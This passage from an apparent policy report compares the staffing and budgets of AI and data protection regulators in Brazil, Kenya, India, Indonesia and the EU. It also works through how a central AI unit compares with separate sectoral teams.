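| AI safety unit in the EU's AI Office | About 40 people | October 2026 |

The figures are not fully comparable, because Kenya's is an estimate of what the office needs over several years and Brazil's leaves out most of the pay of permanent officials. None of the four data protection bodies works only on AI.

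The president of Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) gave the Chamber of Deputies an unusually full account of the authority's resources in *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Ortunho Junior, 2025). Its staff roughly doubled from 77 in 2022 to 157 in 2025 (218 with contractors and interns), while its budget fell from R$38.1 million to R$14.0 million. The R$15.6 million planned for 2026 was well short of the R$24.7 million the ANPD said it would need to stay the same size and the R$39.0 million it would need to expand.

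Under Bill 2338, the ANPD would coordinate regulators with much larger budgets. The 2026 budget proposal gave the telecoms regulator Anatel about 13 times as much for running costs as the ANPD, and the health regulator Anvisa more than nine times as much. The ANPD had the least of the 12 agencies that Ortunho Junior compared. AI was only one of 16 subjects on its rulemaking agenda. Since 2021 it had completed 27 enforcement cases and imposed six sanctions, and 55 more cases were in progress.

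Brazil's government has tried to fix the staffing problem by converting posts. A provisional measure turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency in September 2025, and Congress made the change permanent in Law 15.352 of 25 February 2026. The law's annex converts 797 clerical posts in the social security, health and labour service into 200 posts for data protection specialists and 18 management positions (Câmara dos Deputados, 2026). The clerical posts were vacant, according to the summary by Senado Federal.

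The 200 new posts will take time to fill because candidates must first pass a competitive public examination. The ANPD also ran a selection in 2025 for up to 213 temporary staff. Counting permanent, temporary and appointed staff together, Palhares and Villela (2026), in *Cronologia*, estimate that the agency could have more than 400 people in 2026. If the ANPD fills most of those posts, it will be far better staffed than its Indian and Indonesian counterparts. It will also have more work, because a 2025 law on children's safety online gave it a large new task.

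In 2021 Kenya's data protection commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, said her office needed at least Sh1.3 billion for that financial year, mostly to recruit staff, according to The Standard. Three years later KIPPRA, a public policy institute, found that the office's budget was still far below those of similar offices abroad (The Star, 2024). The office's plan for 2025–2029 would cost Sh12.64 billion. Kassait told Kenya News Agency (2025) that "the resource envelope is becoming narrower" and that the office would seek help from industry and others to cover the shortfall. This could compromise the office's independence if it investigates companies that contribute.

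By January 2026 the office had received 9,061 complaints, issued 184 compensation orders and settled another 84 cases through mediation and similar methods, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It had this workload before it took on AI, though the figures don't show how many complaints are still waiting, because the office may have rejected some or closed them in other ways. Kassait, its only leader so far, is due to leave this year at the end of a non-renewable six-year term, and allAfrica reported in August that the search for a successor had begun.

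Kenya's national AI strategy would cost 152 billion shillings (about US$1.2 billion), 12 times as much as the data protection office's plan. Most of the strategy concerns infrastructure, data, research and skills, so Kenya would not be choosing between the two. But setting aside 1% of the strategy's cost for oversight would provide 1.5 billion shillings, more than the whole office said it needed in 2021.

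India's Data Protection Board has a small and erratic budget. The government allocated ₹5 crore (50 million rupees) for 2025–26, mostly for salaries and other running costs (Mathew, *Union Budget*, 2025). It later cut that to ₹2 crore (PAI Platform, *DPDP Rules 2025 + Data Protection Board*, 2025), probably because the Board barely existed. For 2026–27 it allocated ₹10 crore.

The chair will earn ₹450,000 a month and each member ₹400,000, according to NewsX (2026). A chair and four members would cost about ₹2.5 crore a year, a quarter of the Board's ₹10 crore budget. The rest has to cover all other expenses, including investigators and technology, in a country of more than 1.4 billion people. The Press Information Bureau describes the Board as fully digital, with complaints filed online. This should save money on offices and clerks, but the Board will still need people who can work out whether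 a company's model misused personal data.

The government established the Board on 13 November 2025 but did not invite applications for its chair and members until 6 May 2026, according to DPDP Wiki. Sectoral oversight in India depends on general laws to cover fields such as hiring, so a Board without members seriously weakens the case for this approach.

India's AI Safety Institute is a network, so it can borrow researchers from universities, which is much cheaper than building a laboratory. But the government's AI programme, approved in 2024, set aside only ₹20.46 crore over five years for all of its "safe and trusted AI" work, about 0.2% of the programme's ₹10,372 crore total. The institute has to share that money with research projects.

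Indonesia still has no data protection authority. Officials prepared the presidential regulation to create one between 2022 and 2024, but the Ministry of Law was still reconciling the text with other laws in 2026, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia to establish independent personal data protection agency* (2026). Kurniawan's *Indonesia sets detailed data protection rules, but enforcement gaps remain* (2026) explains that the delay is becoming urgent because detailed rules on subjects including automated decisions take effect on 16 January 2027, and some of them, such as those on impact assessments, depend on the authority.

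Under the draft, the new authority would take over the staff of the communications ministry's data protection unit, according to the law firm AHP (2026). This is a sensible plan for the first months because the authority could open with experienced people, although Indonesia would have no more of them than before. In RRI's *Indonesia Finalizes AI Roadmap and Data Protection Regulation* (2026), the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, promised that the authority would operate independently but said it would report to the President through the ministry. Staff who came from the ministry and report through it may find it hard to investigate the ministry's own AI projects.

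### The EU's missing authorities

The EU is much richer than any of these countries, and it has had trouble too. By 2 August 2025, every member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that test products. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the AI Act, found on 17 June 2026 that nine of the 27 had named both. Another 12 had named one or had plans under way, and six had named none.

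The European Commission's figures confirm the delay but not the exact number, because they count each country's single point of contact, the authority that deals with the public and with other governments. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted eight in March. In April the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed eight, three of them awaiting a final national decision. The list omitted Hungary, which had named both its authorities by decree, and included Latvia, whose government had not finished assigning the work.

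The position has improved in some countries since June. According to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*, Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July and put the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy, in charge of AI. That brings the total to at least ten. A day later Austria still had no authority, which the opposition Greens blamed on a year of arguments over who should be responsible, in a statement carried by APA-OTS, *Grüne/Zorba* (2026). The Greens have an interest in saying so, but the tracker also listed Austria as having named no authority.

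Even the count of nine was too high, because it included Denmark. Denmark had named its authorities in a 2025 law, but when the AI Act's transparency duties began in August 2026, the Danish ministry said it was still choosing the authorities to supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill to settle the matter had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. The head of the country's data ethics council objected that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain, and an industry group pointed out that companies could not postpone their own compliance.

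The delays are not clear evidence for either model. Among the nine, Cyprus gave the whole job to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided it among 15 existing bodies. The countries running late included some that planned to use one regulator and some that planned to use many. The AI Act also requires the authorities that governments name to have adequate staff, money and technical resources, and a government can meet the deadline for naming one without meeting that requirement.

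The unit in the EU's AI Office that gained powers over the most advanced models in August had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October it had about 40, and limited staff and money had hampered enforcement of the EU AI Act, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies, so the unit has little more than one person per company. Other parts of the Office and national authorities also enforce the Act, but they mostly deal with other duties.

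AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase its AI Act team to 160 by 2030, and says that a team of the present size is likely to act mainly on complaints. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reports that another group of experts wants a single European agency to enforce all the EU's digital laws. If the EU, with about 450 million people, has to consider pooling its specialists further, Kenya is unlikely to be able to staff a separate AI team in every regulator.

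### A simple staffing comparison

If a country has six regulators that supervise AI in their own sectors, and each needs eight AI specialists, the country needs 48. If it instead set up a central unit of 20 and placed two liaison staff in each regulator, it would need 32, a third fewer.

The result depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Separate teams | Central unit and liaison staff |
|---|---|---|
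| Six regulators, eight specialists each | 48 | 32 |
| Only three regulators need AI specialists | 24 | 26 |
| Five specialists per regulator are enough | 30 | 32 |
| Each regulator needs four liaison staff | 48 | 44 |
| The unit is a new agency with 15 support staff | 48 | 47 |

The central unit saves staff if it employs fewer people than the total number of specialists the regulators no longer need. In the first row, six regulators each need six fewer specialists, or 36 in total, and the unit employs 20, so the saving is 16.

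Pooling is therefore worthwhile when many regulators need large teams. India may reach that point, but a smaller country probably has not if only its central bank and telecoms regulator have started work on AI. The last row shows why Brazil's senators preferred the ANPD to a new agency. An existing authority already has most of the lawyers, accountants and offices it needs, so more of the new money can go to specialists.

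A government could also spend the saving on higher pay. For the cost of 48 salaries, it could employ 32 people at 50% higher pay, which would help it compete with technology companies. Civil service pay scales may forbid this, and examiners elsewhere would resent it, but the ability to pay more may be the best argument for a central unit in a country where specialists keep leaving for the private sector.

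However, 32 people in a central unit cannot do everything that 48 people in six separate teams can. Suppose that in each team of eight, three people develop testing methods and five inspect companies. That makes 18 people on methods, many of them duplicating each other's work, and 30 inspectors. A central unit might need only six people for methods, which leaves 26 inspectors, including the liaison staff. Twelve of the 16 posts saved would then come from methods work, but the country would also have four fewer inspectors.

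The larger loss is in knowledge of each sector, because the number of AI specialists who work inside a regulator falls from 48 to 12. For example, a credit model might be trained on Indian loans from 2020, when the RBI let borrowers suspend their payments because of the pandemic. Many people who could not pay did not count as in default, so the model may learn that risky borrowers are safe. A software tester could find that the data are complete and the model is accurate on them, while someone who has examined banks would ask about the suspended payments.

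Two liaison officers can pass on such knowledge if the central unit asks them early enough. But if one of them resigns, the link between the unit and a whole industry depends on one person. In an emergency, though, the central unit can send ten people to a single sector for a month, whereas a banking regulator with its own team has only eight.

### Ways to get more from a small staff

A single laboratory could test a vendor's scoring product once and give the results to the banking, insurance and telecoms regulators, which would each decide how to respond. This keeps legal decisions with the people who know the sector and avoids most of the duplicated work in the staffing example. India's AI Safety Institute could do this if it had more money. However, banking secrecy may prevent the central bank from sharing a model or its data, and the laboratory would need a rule for whose tests come first.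 Regulators that depend on the same result may also all miss the same fault.

Brazil's ANPD relied heavily on officials seconded from other public bodies in its early years, since it had no career service of its own until 2025. This let it grow quickly, and people from health or consumer agencies brought knowledge of those fields. But their home agencies have to do without them, and the regulator loses what they have learned about AI when they go back. Secondments from companies would bring more technical skill, but also a conflict of interest if the person later returns to a firm that the regulator inspects.

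**Regional pooling.** The EU's AI Office lets 27 countries share specialists. East African countries, including Kenya, have tried a less ambitious version for medicines. Experts from several national regulators assess a new drug application together, and each country then makes its own decision. The same method could suit lending apps that operate in several of these countries, since much of the software is the same. The countries would need to agree on what to test but would not need a common AI law, so the work could start before Kenya's Senate returns to the subject. Joint assessment would be less useful for a welfare system that one government has built for itself.

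Running a regulatory sandbox develops officials' skills but takes up their time. At the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, the few officials who run the sandbox are also needed for inspections. The ANPD can afford its three-company sandbox mainly because other organisations help to pay for it. It shares the work with the University of São Paulo and the United Nations Development Programme, and has support from CAF, a Latin American development bank. By comparison, the British regulators' advice pilot cost about £1.3 million to help 20 companies, which is more than half of the ANPD's planned running costs for 2026.
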